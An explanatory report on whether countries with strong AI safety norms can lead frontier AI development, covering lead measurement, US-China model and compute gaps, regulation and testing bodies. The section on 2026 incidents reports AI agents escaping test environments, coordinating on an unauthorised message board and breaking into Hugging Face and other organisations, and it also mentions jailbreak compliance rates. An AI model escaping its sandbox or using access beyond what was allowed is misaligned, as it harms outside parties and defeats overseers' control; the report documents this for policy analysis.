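# Can countries with strong safety norms lead AI development, and what would their lead change?

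## What would it mean for safety-focused countries to lead in AI?

A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, known as frontier models. Some of the people building them expect to reach transformative AI within a few years, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. They often warn about it too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that AI might seize power, that autocratic states might use it for repression and that individuals might use it to make biological weapons, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*.

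One proposed response to these dangers is for careful developers to lead by enough that they have time for safety work. Building powerful AI in haste is dangerous because developers need time to test a system, find its faults and correct them. A developer that takes an extra month to test risks being overtaken unless its rivals are far behind. Using this extra time for safety work instead of further capability is called "spending a lead".

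Countries, as well as companies, can be safety-focused. A safety-focused jurisdiction is a country or bloc whose laws, institutions and developers restrain dangerous AI work more than those of its rivals. The standard is comparative, so a country with weak rules can meet it if its rivals' rules are weaker.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

The proposal's first premise is that governments can choose which countries develop powerful AI before others do. To do this, they must slow diffusion, which is the spread of a technology, or the knowledge behind it, to those who do not have it. So far, they have mainly used export controls, which limit the sale of chips, chip-making equipment or other technology abroad.

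The case for such a lead also assumes that the leading countries will take more care than their rivals would have taken in the same position. A lead gives them time to be cautious but doesn't ensure that they will use it that way. Nor does a lead over foreign rivals remove competition at home, where two companies can still pressure each other to move quickly, however far behind the nearest foreign competitor is.

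Then there is a claim about outcomes, that the world ends up safer because a careful country was first. This can fail even where governments control the location and the leader behaves well. Suppose that the leader builds a dangerous capability, guards it responsibly, and in doing so shows everyone else that it can be built. Less careful developers may then have it sooner than if nobody had gone ahead. Much depends on the order of arrival: which comes first among dangerous capabilities, safety knowledge and defences, and which country reaches each first. (The deliberate attempt to bring protective technologies forward and hold dangerous ones back has a name of its own, differential technological development.)

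Policy writing tends to conflate where AI is developed with how safely it is developed. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, moves in a single sentence from democracies controlling the production of advanced chips to democracies ensuring that the technologies built on those chips develop "safely and ethically to broadly benefit the world". Control over chips affects where AI is developed, but whether the companies that receive the chips use them carefully depends on their incentives and the law they work under, and chip policy determines neither.

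### How to measure a lead

People usually state a lead in months, but "ten months ahead" can mean quite different things, so it helps to distinguish three measures. The capability gap is how much more capable the leader's best model is than the follower's on the same date. The calendar lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to match the leader if the leader stopped today.

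In a hypothetical example, the leader's best model scores 100 on some scale, the follower's scores 80, and the leader has been gaining 2 points a month.

| Measure | How to find it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 100 − 80 | 20 points |
| Calendar lag | 20 points at the leader's 2 a month | 10 months |
| Catch-up time, fast follower | 20 points at 4 a month | 5 months |
| Catch-up time, slow follower | 20 points at 1 a month | 20 months |

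The follower might gain 4 points a month because copying is easier than discovering, or only 1 because it is short of chips or the leader's halt leaves it with nothing new to copy. The calendar lag is ten months in either case, but a leader that stopped for six months of safety work would fall behind the fast follower and stay comfortably ahead of the slow one. Catch-up time is therefore the most important measure for anyone who hopes to use a lead this way. It is also the hardest to observe, because it describes something that has not happened.

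A given lag can also matter more when progress is faster. If the leader had been gaining 4 points a month instead of 2, the same ten-month lag would amount to a gap of 40 points instead of 20.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) sets a target of a 12-to-24-month lead for democracies in frontier capabilities. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain if they were held back. If the lead means that the follower's capabilities match those the leader had 12 to 24 months earlier, the leader could pause for that long before the follower caught up only if the follower made the same advances at the pace the leader did.

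### Leads in chips, in models and in use

A country can also be ahead in one part of AI and behind in another. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a late 2025 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander divides AI into three layers: compute, models and applications.

Compute means the chips and running time that developers use to train and operate AI models. Chips differ in power, so analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the compute of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used American AI chip. Developers use compute to train models, serve customers, and run experiments to find better training methods. Anthropic argues that a country short of chips can't simply make up for it with better methods, because finding those methods also takes compute. Alexander estimates that having ten times a rival's compute gives a lead of about one to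 two years, or between half a generation and a full generation of models.

A lead in chips does not produce an equal lead in models, however, because models are easier to copy than chip factories. A follower can use distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. This spares it part of the work of discovery. A developer also gives up its lead in a particular model when it releases that model as open-weight, publishing the trained parameters (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) so that anyone can download and run it. Anthropic points out that users can also strip out such a model's safeguards, so the developer cannot ensure that they stay in place. In May 2026, Anthropic put the American lead in models at several months or more, much less than the lead in chips might suggest, and attributed China's closeness to its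 talent, to gaps in the export controls and to distillation.

Countries also compete to put AI into everyday use. Alexander describes a Chinese strategy, which some observers call "fast follow", of accepting models a year or two behind the American ones, keeping the lag from growing, and putting those models to work sooner in factories, robots, drones and missile targeting. On this reasoning, a weaker model inside ten thousand machines is worth more than a stronger one that answers questions in a data centre. Anthropic also accepts that quick adoption at home and cheap exports could outweigh the disadvantage of weaker models. Alexander says the strategy makes sense only if AI never becomes so capable that a year or two decides everything, and he thinks most Chinese planners do not expect AI to become that capable.

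For the safety proposal, a lead in models matters most. New dangerous capabilities tend to appear first in frontier models, and a developer that is ahead can use its lead to hold such a model back or work on its faults. A lead in chips helps a country gain a lead in models. A lead in everyday use of AI brings wealth and military strength but doesn't give developers more time for testing.

### Where the idea comes from

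The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave an early and influential statement of this reasoning. He argued that teams racing to build a superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds human ability in practically every field, would move faster and put less effort into keeping it under control. The pressure to do so would depend partly on how close the race was, because a project with a large lead would have time for precautions that a project barely ahead would not. This argument applies to projects in any country. As a remedy, Bostrom leaned towards collaboration, which he thought would reduce the haste, and he wanted the project to serve all of humanity.

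In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a national strategy based on the leader's margin over its rivals. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter in his essay series *Situational Awareness*, makes both a military and a safety argument for that lead.

The military argument rests on the premise that AI systems will do the work of enormous numbers of scientists and engineers, fitting decades of weapons development into a few years. Aschenbrenner compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991, in which he credits the American-led coalition with a technological advantage of 20 to 30 years. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks. He puts Iraqi losses at 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, perhaps even against a rival's nuclear forces. A dictator with that advantage could also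 make his rule permanent, since machines would replace the soldiers and police who might otherwise turn on him.

Aschenbrenner's safety argument concerns what he calls the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and progress becomes very fast. Developers would then face new problems in making the systems trustworthy. They might need to delay by six months at a critical moment, or move a large share of their compute to alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Aschenbrenner contrasts a lead of two years with a lead of two months. If the follower moves at the leader's former pace, a six-month delay would leave a country with a two-year lead 18 months ahead, but would put one with a two-month lead four months behind. He expects that a country with the shorter lead would not slow down.

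Aschenbrenner dismisses a treaty between equals as fanciful, because either side could win everything by secretly breaking it. An agreement would come later, once the United States was clearly going to win. The United States would then offer China and others non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for safety norms and limits on the spread of the technology. This plan depends on much better security at American laboratories. Without it, he writes, China could steal the key methods or the finished models and then finish first by taking less care.

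He leaves a difficulty unresolved. The lead is meant both to allow time for delay and to give the United States the overwhelming position from which it offers terms, but months used for the first are no longer available for the second. A two-year lead may be enough for both, but a nine-month lead probably would not be.

Amodei published his version the same year in the essay "Machines of Loving Grace". *The Hopium Wars*, a reply by the physicist Max Tegmark, quotes the central passage. Under Amodei's plan, a coalition of democracies would seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to any country willing to support its strategy for promoting democracy. Amodei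 compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and would eventually do better by accepting the same offer.

His stated reasons are political. In a passage that North (2025) reprints, he writes that democracies need to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, both to avoid being overpowered by authoritarian states and to prevent human rights abuses inside those states. He wants the coalition in this passage to move fast, and doesn't mention that it might use its advantage to go slowly. Anthropic's 2026 paper does connect a lead with caution, warning that neck-and-neck competition would push companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate.

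The leader is a careful project in Bostrom's argument and a democratic coalition in these later texts. There are good reasons to prefer that a democracy hold great power, and Aschenbrenner gives one of the better ones. He trusts democracies because they can correct errors, and he doesn't assume that their values are right. But a democracy can still regulate its AI companies lightly, so democratic leadership is a reason to expect safety only to the extent that the leading democracies are also careful.

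### The main objections

Critics disagree about whether AI development has a finish line that a country could reach first. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that it doesn't, so a lead gives a temporary advantage that the leader must keep working to maintain. They allow for one exception, AI that improves itself, but doubt that it would give a lasting advantage, because returns usually diminish and chips and electricity would still limit the pace of progress. Anthropic also rejects the idea of a finish line, though it wants the lead that Arbel and Tokson think is overrated, while Aschenbrenner's plan depends on something close to a finish line.

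Another objection is that leads leak away. Arbel and Tokson point to OpenAI's o1, the company's first model built to reason at length before answering, which appeared in September 2024; the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later, although OpenAI had disclosed little about its methods. (They concede that leads in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades.)

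Other critics doubt that leading countries slow down. A country organised to win a race has rewarded speed, and its companies can cite the foreign threat whenever someone asks them to wait.

The last objection is that a country's attempt to lead provokes its rival to race. Tegmark argues that an American race for the lead virtually guarantees a Chinese one, with both sides cutting corners on systems that neither can control. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique from July 2024, argues that describing AI as a national security contest makes a dangerous contest more likely. Critics who raise this objection usually prefer a common rule that limits the speed of development for every developer it covers.

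## How far ahead are the leading countries?

In late 2026, the best Chinese AI models trailed the best American ones by roughly six or seven months on most independent tests, and no third country had a model at the frontier. Public leaderboards often show a much smaller gap, and in July 2026 several commentators declared that the gap had closed. The American lead in compute is larger, at an estimated 7 to 16 times what China has.

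### The lag between Chinese and American models

The best measurements come from organisations that test models or pool many test results. Epoch AI, a research institute, compares Chinese models with American ones and, separately, open-weight models with closed ones, whose parameters are private. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers another. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking skills. All the figures below are lags in calendar time.

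| Source | Models behind the frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months overall, 4 on cyber tasks |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks |

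Epoch's figures rest on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. The statistical method, item response theory, comes from school testing. It estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the students together, so examiners can compare students who sat different papers. Here the students are AI models. In CAISI's version, a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

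1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

This is one half when capability equals difficulty, and it approaches certainty as capability rises further.

Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier, with 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 lagged by about five months on this measure. But Epoch AI gives a range of 148.4 to 159.3 for Kimi K2.6, wide enough to make the lag several months shorter or longer.

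Most of the best open-weight models are now Chinese. Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by four months looks low compared with its other figures. The gap averaged 8 points over the same period, and Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress.

The choice of tests matters at least as much as the statistics. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were two months old, while CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. On one public set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can choose which results to publish, and public questions may have been in the models'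 training data. SPAR, a research programme for students, found that self-reported scores averaged 5 percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between American and Chinese developers.

AISI's cyber figures come from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as American models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the cyber gap narrowed. AISI warns that the result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two American models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed in April 2026.

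### Why leaderboards show near-parity

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7% and described it as largely closed, as Caixin Global (2026) reported. The figure comes from Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the underlying scores as 1,503 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for the leading Chinese model.

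Arena's scores work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two players matters. A difference of 39 points means that voters would prefer the American answer about 56% of the time. Stating the gap as 2.7% means little, because the scale has no natural zero. Subtracting 1,000 from every score would turn 2.7% into 8.4% without changing the predicted votes.

CAISI's scale has the same spacing. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 199 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, a newer model than the one in Stanford's comparison, which gives Opus about three times the odds of solving a given task. Both results can be right, because either model can handle most things people ask a chatbot, so votes depend on clarity and style. Few voters can check an answer to a very hard question, so a lead in the hardest work barely shows in the votes.

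Percentages from other rankings have similar problems. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, a July 2026 article on ChinaTechNews, reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the gap was 6% in June, down from between 10% and 15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. Neither percentage converts directly into months, because the last few points on a test are often much harder to gain than the first.

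Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, prompted the loudest claims that China had caught up. It was released on 16 July 2026 and beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in Arena's tests of web-page coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated this result as the end of the American advantage. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, also concluded that China had caught up.

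In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated how far Kimi K3 lagged behind the US frontier on two indexes. It was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, a popular commercial ranking, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch's index. Kimi K3 is strong at short programming tasks and at working on its own with software tools, which together make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch's index includes advanced mathematics, where Kimi K3 did worse than an American model seven months older.

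The gap was even wider in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used the same simulated company network as AISI's earlier study. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. The testers also asked for attacks on 41 known flaws in Chrome's software. The best American models gained the ability to run code of their own choosing for 20 of the 41 on average, and Kimi K3 never did. The Decoder connects the uneven results with allegations that Moonshot distilled American models. That would make sense, because a distilled model learns from the answers other models give, and American developers block many requests for help with hacking.

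Later estimates still put China months behind. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall behind by up to nine months. In December, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the lag at six and a half months. A single release can move a ranking by months in either direction, so the average over several models is a better guide than the newest one.

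These figures probably understate the lead in one respect, because they date models by public release. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. If Chinese developers release models sooner after finishing them, perhaps because they test them less, the lead is longer when measured by finished models than by released ones.

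Calendar lag also differs from catch-up time, the measure that matters most when a country uses up its lead. Kimi K3's calendar lag was about five months, but Scaling01 projects that Chinese models will not reach Mythos Preview's level until around March 2027, nearly eight months after Kimi K3 appeared. This projection extends a trend line and could be off by a few months either way. The trend includes whatever Chinese developers learn from new American models as they come out.

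### The lead in compute

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to customs and production records in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That is a ratio of about seven to one, though 80,000 Hours puts it at 16 to one.

The estimates may disagree partly because they count different things. American companies own data centres in other countries, so the United States has more compute when it is counted by owner than by location. Epoch AI's count by owner also leaves out smuggled chips, which may make up about a third of China's compute. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat their Chinese figures as lower bounds because China discloses little about its data centres.

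The ratio has probably been growing. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, who writes about Chinese technology, argued in The Freedom Frequency in November 2026 that the compute gap is still widening because American developers receive the newest chips while Chinese developers rent or smuggle what they can. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, in Tennessee. Planned spending also suggests that the gap is growing. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the five largest American cloud and internet companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026, mainly in AI infrastructure, and their Chinese counterparts about $102 billion.

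Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, the last twelve months account for about 60% of all the AI computing power ever sold, so any total since 2022 mostly reflects recent sales.

### Why a large lead in chips gives a short lead in models

Fast growth turns a large ratio into a short time. The compute behind the most notable models has grown by 4.1 times a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). A follower with a seventh of the leader's compute therefore has what the leader had when its own total was seven times smaller. The formula is

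lag in years = log(compute ratio) / log(yearly growth)

which gives about 17 months for a ratio of seven.

Methods also improve and spread. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods triple what each unit of compute can achieve every year, and that the follower learns them at once. The follower then has fewer chips than the leader, but uses better methods than the leader had a year ago. Total progress is 4.1 × 3, or about 12 times a year, so the lag shrinks.

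| American compute as a multiple of China's | Lag from compute alone | Lag if methods also improve and spread at once |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 17 months | 9 months |
| 16 | 24 months | 13 months |

Heffernan reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, used Epoch's index and also estimated that a 16-fold advantage amounts to a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimated that distillation lets Chinese developers recover roughly half of that time, which leaves the six and a half months that 80,000 Hours cites. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, gives distillation less credit. She told DW that Kimi K3 owed much of its success to talent, infrastructure and resources (*US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground*, 2026).

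The national ratio is also a poor guide to how much compute goes into any one model. American cloud companies rent out some of their chips and use others to run search engines, choose advertisements and train AI. Even a huge difference in training compute can produce a small difference in results. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used about 120 times as much training compute as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, though its figure for the American model is speculative. Grok 4 scored 147.4, and the Chinese model, released four months later, scored 145.1.

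### Where other countries stand

About 18% of the compute is outside the United States and China, spread across the European Union, Britain, Japan, the Gulf states and all other countries. Little of it trains frontier models. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg finds from Epoch's records that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train these models. Many of the chips elsewhere probably serve local users or belong to American companies.

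France has the best-known European developer, Mistral AI. Mistral Medium 3 scored 134.9 on Epoch's index in May 2025, about eight months after OpenAI had passed that level. DeepSeek's R1 had scored 139.3 that January, so Mistral was behind China too. Scaling01 thinks Europe has the money and talent to compete but has shown no serious interest in doing so.

Britain's position depends on how one counts Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and an American owner. Epoch used to list DeepMind's models under both countries but now lists them only under the United States. The Gulf states matter more as investors and data centre hosts than as developers. None of these countries could soon lead on its own, so a coalition of careful countries would depend on the United States for its lead in models.

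### Putting AI to use

It is much harder to say who leads in everyday use, because the available measures conflict. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. ByteDance's chatbot, the largest Chinese one that 80,000 Hours names, has about 380 million monthly users, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users.

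Revenue understates how widely people use Chinese models, though, since many are free to download and the rest are cheap. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek report, describes a test in which seven models built the same online coffee shop. Most of the sites worked fully. Building the site cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max, the cheapest, although OpenAI's budget model cost only $4.35. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase use Chinese models. A San Francisco start-up cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by switching most of its work to a Chinese model.

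DW reports that these models are widely used in China's businesses, government services and consumer devices. The country also installs more industrial robots than the United States and has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with roughly 200 in the United States. Wang counts this power supply among China's main strengths, along with better-organised efforts to spread AI through the economy. But Qian, a researcher at the AI governance centre GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many accounts of a Chinese advantage treat ambitions as achievements and generalise from a few examples.

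### The gaps between American companies

The United States has led throughout this period, but no single American company has. Scores from Epoch AI, with a figure for Fable 5 from scaling01, give this order between November 2025 and June 2026:

| Company in the lead | Model that took the lead | Released | Score | Time before another company passed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 23 days |
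| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.2 | 70 days |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 | 14 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 | 96 days |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 160 | – |

The median stay at the top was between six and seven weeks. Most of the differences are smaller than the margins of error, so the exact order is uncertain. The table leaves out Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use. Its estimated score of 161 would have put Anthropic ahead in April.

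A leading country's third-place company can be behind the best foreign developer. In July 2026, scaling01 found that Google was already behind the leading Chinese developers on the Artificial Analysis index. The American lead then came from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the time separating those two companies was much shorter than the country's lead over China.

The lead among Chinese companies also changes hands. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot have all produced models near the top of the Chinese field since the start of 2025. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. China's lag depends on whichever of its companies does best, and with so many of them, trouble at any one does little to lengthen it.

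## Are the countries in front also the most careful?

The most capable models come from the United States, which has no federal law on how companies must build or test them. The European Union has the strictest binding rules on such models but no developer at the frontier. China controls public AI services more tightly than the United States does, but its developers publish less about dangerous capabilities than the best American ones. Britain has a strong testing institute but no law requiring companies to work with it.

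A country can therefore seem careful or careless depending on which evidence is considered. Its laws show what developers must do before anyone comes to harm, and its public testing bodies show whether the government can check developers' claims. Neither covers everything that happens inside a laboratory, so developers' own conduct also matters. The hardest test is whether rules and habits last once they cost money or threaten a lead, because that is when the proposal relies on them.

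### What the law requires

American developers have made promises at the national level. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It has no legal force. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, particularly for hacking, biological and chemical threats, and to prevent them from breaking into outside systems. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company is also to have an internal team and an outside auditor to check these controls, and a board committee that hears from both.

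The Accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company has a good deal of say over who examines it and how. There is little to assess until the signatories hire auditors and put minimum internal standards in place. They have since agreed to do the first by the end of 2026 and the second by 31 January 2027, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports.

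The binding American rules come from the states. California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) puts the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident at 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. New York and Illinois have passed very similar laws.

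| Law | In force | Independent checks | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | None required | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | January 2027 | Yearly audit from 2028 | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU, AI Act (general-purpose models) | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | The European Commission can test models itself | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher |

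The state laws focus on transparency and put few limits on what a company may build, as DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) observes. A developer writes its own framework and must then follow it. Even the Illinois auditor will judge only whether the company has followed its framework, and the company may remove passages from the report before the state sees it. An earlier text of California's SB 53, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required audits from 2030, but the final version left them out. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to California's full duties.

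The EU's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. A company with $20 billion in revenue could face a fine of $600 million. Because the duties apply to any model on that market, wherever it was built, the EU can influence frontier models without producing any. It has much less power over a model that an American company is still testing at home. The Commission has also been enforcing these duties for only a few months, so it is too early to tell how firmly it will act.

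China has had binding rules since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect. Companies that offer a service to the Chinese public must keep its output within the law, and those whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. American federal law has no comparable check before release. But the measures mostly concern what chatbots tell the public, and they exempt research and models that the public cannot use. A developer could satisfy them without testing whether its model can help build a weapon or escape from a test environment. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and expanded in 2025, does discuss weapons and loss of human control, but it is guidance and carries no penalties.

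Britain has no law like these. In 2025 its government kept delaying AI legislation while it published a plan for AI's economic opportunities (Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*).

### Who can check what developers claim

Britain does better on testing. In 2023 its government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became AISI, which measured the hacking skills of Chinese and American models cited in the previous section. Few other governments could have produced those measurements. But AISI can test a model before release only if the developer cooperates, and developers can legally refuse.

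The American testing body, CAISI, has a similar weakness. In June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to seek access to advanced models a month before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). PPC Land (2026) attributes the delay in signing the longer version to pushback from industry, including David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI. The arrangement is voluntary, and a month may be too short to find and fix a serious fault.

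The US government can still act forcefully. On 12 June it barred Anthropic from releasing its Mythos model to foreigners on national security grounds, and it lifted the ban on 30 June, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The ban restricted who could use the model but did not address how Anthropic had tested it. Of the four jurisdictions, only the EU has a public body with clear legal power to examine a frontier model for dangerous capabilities against its developer's wishes.

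### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment it believed was isolated from the internet. The agents (copies of the models working on their own with software tools) found a way out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test would be scored.

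Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had got out of their test environments and into the systems of three outside organisations, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traces those breaches to badly configured tests going back to April, so some had gone unreported for about three months.

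California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents and the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents were escaping. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem and that the suit singles it out. No court has ruled on the allegations, but they are consistent with a New York Times investigation, which Basu mentions, that found OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems.

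OpenAI's defence offers little reassurance about the proposal. If every leading laboratory has trouble containing its own models, the country in front has a general problem with the most basic part of safety work, keeping experiments inside the laboratory.

The suit relies on California's public nuisance and unfair competition laws, which are much older and broader than SB 53. SB 53 may not fit the case well. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers theft of a model, a loss of control that injures someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its own developer to get around safety controls. It might not cover an attack on another company's computers that injures nobody. OpenAI has since asked California to close part of this gap by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to bypass a third party's security. In 2024, OpenAI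 opposed a stricter Californian bill, SB 1047.

California sued OpenAI despite having financial reasons to be lenient. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The lawsuit is some of the best evidence that American safety norms can withstand commercial pressure, at least at state level and after harm has occurred.

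### Are American developers more careful than Chinese ones?

The usual evidence that the leading countries are also the most careful is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, publishes twice a year. Seven reviewers grade companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026), an article in the Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun, lists the grades from July 2026. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta received a D+, and DeepSeek received an F.

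Bug's *Ocjene sigurnosti umjetne inteligencije vodećih tvrtki* records that in an earlier edition of the index, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported any testing for high-risk capabilities such as help with bioterrorism or cyberattacks. American models also did better when CAISI tested them in September 2025 with a common jailbreak, a prompt written to defeat a model's safeguards. They complied with 8% of overtly malicious requests, while DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94%. CAISI is an agency of the US government, which is competing with China, and all those models are now old, but the difference was very large.

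American developers have also held models back. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic limited Mythos to a small group of trusted partners because of its hacking ability, and added 150 organisations in June. Chinese developers that release open-weight models can't limit who uses them in this way.

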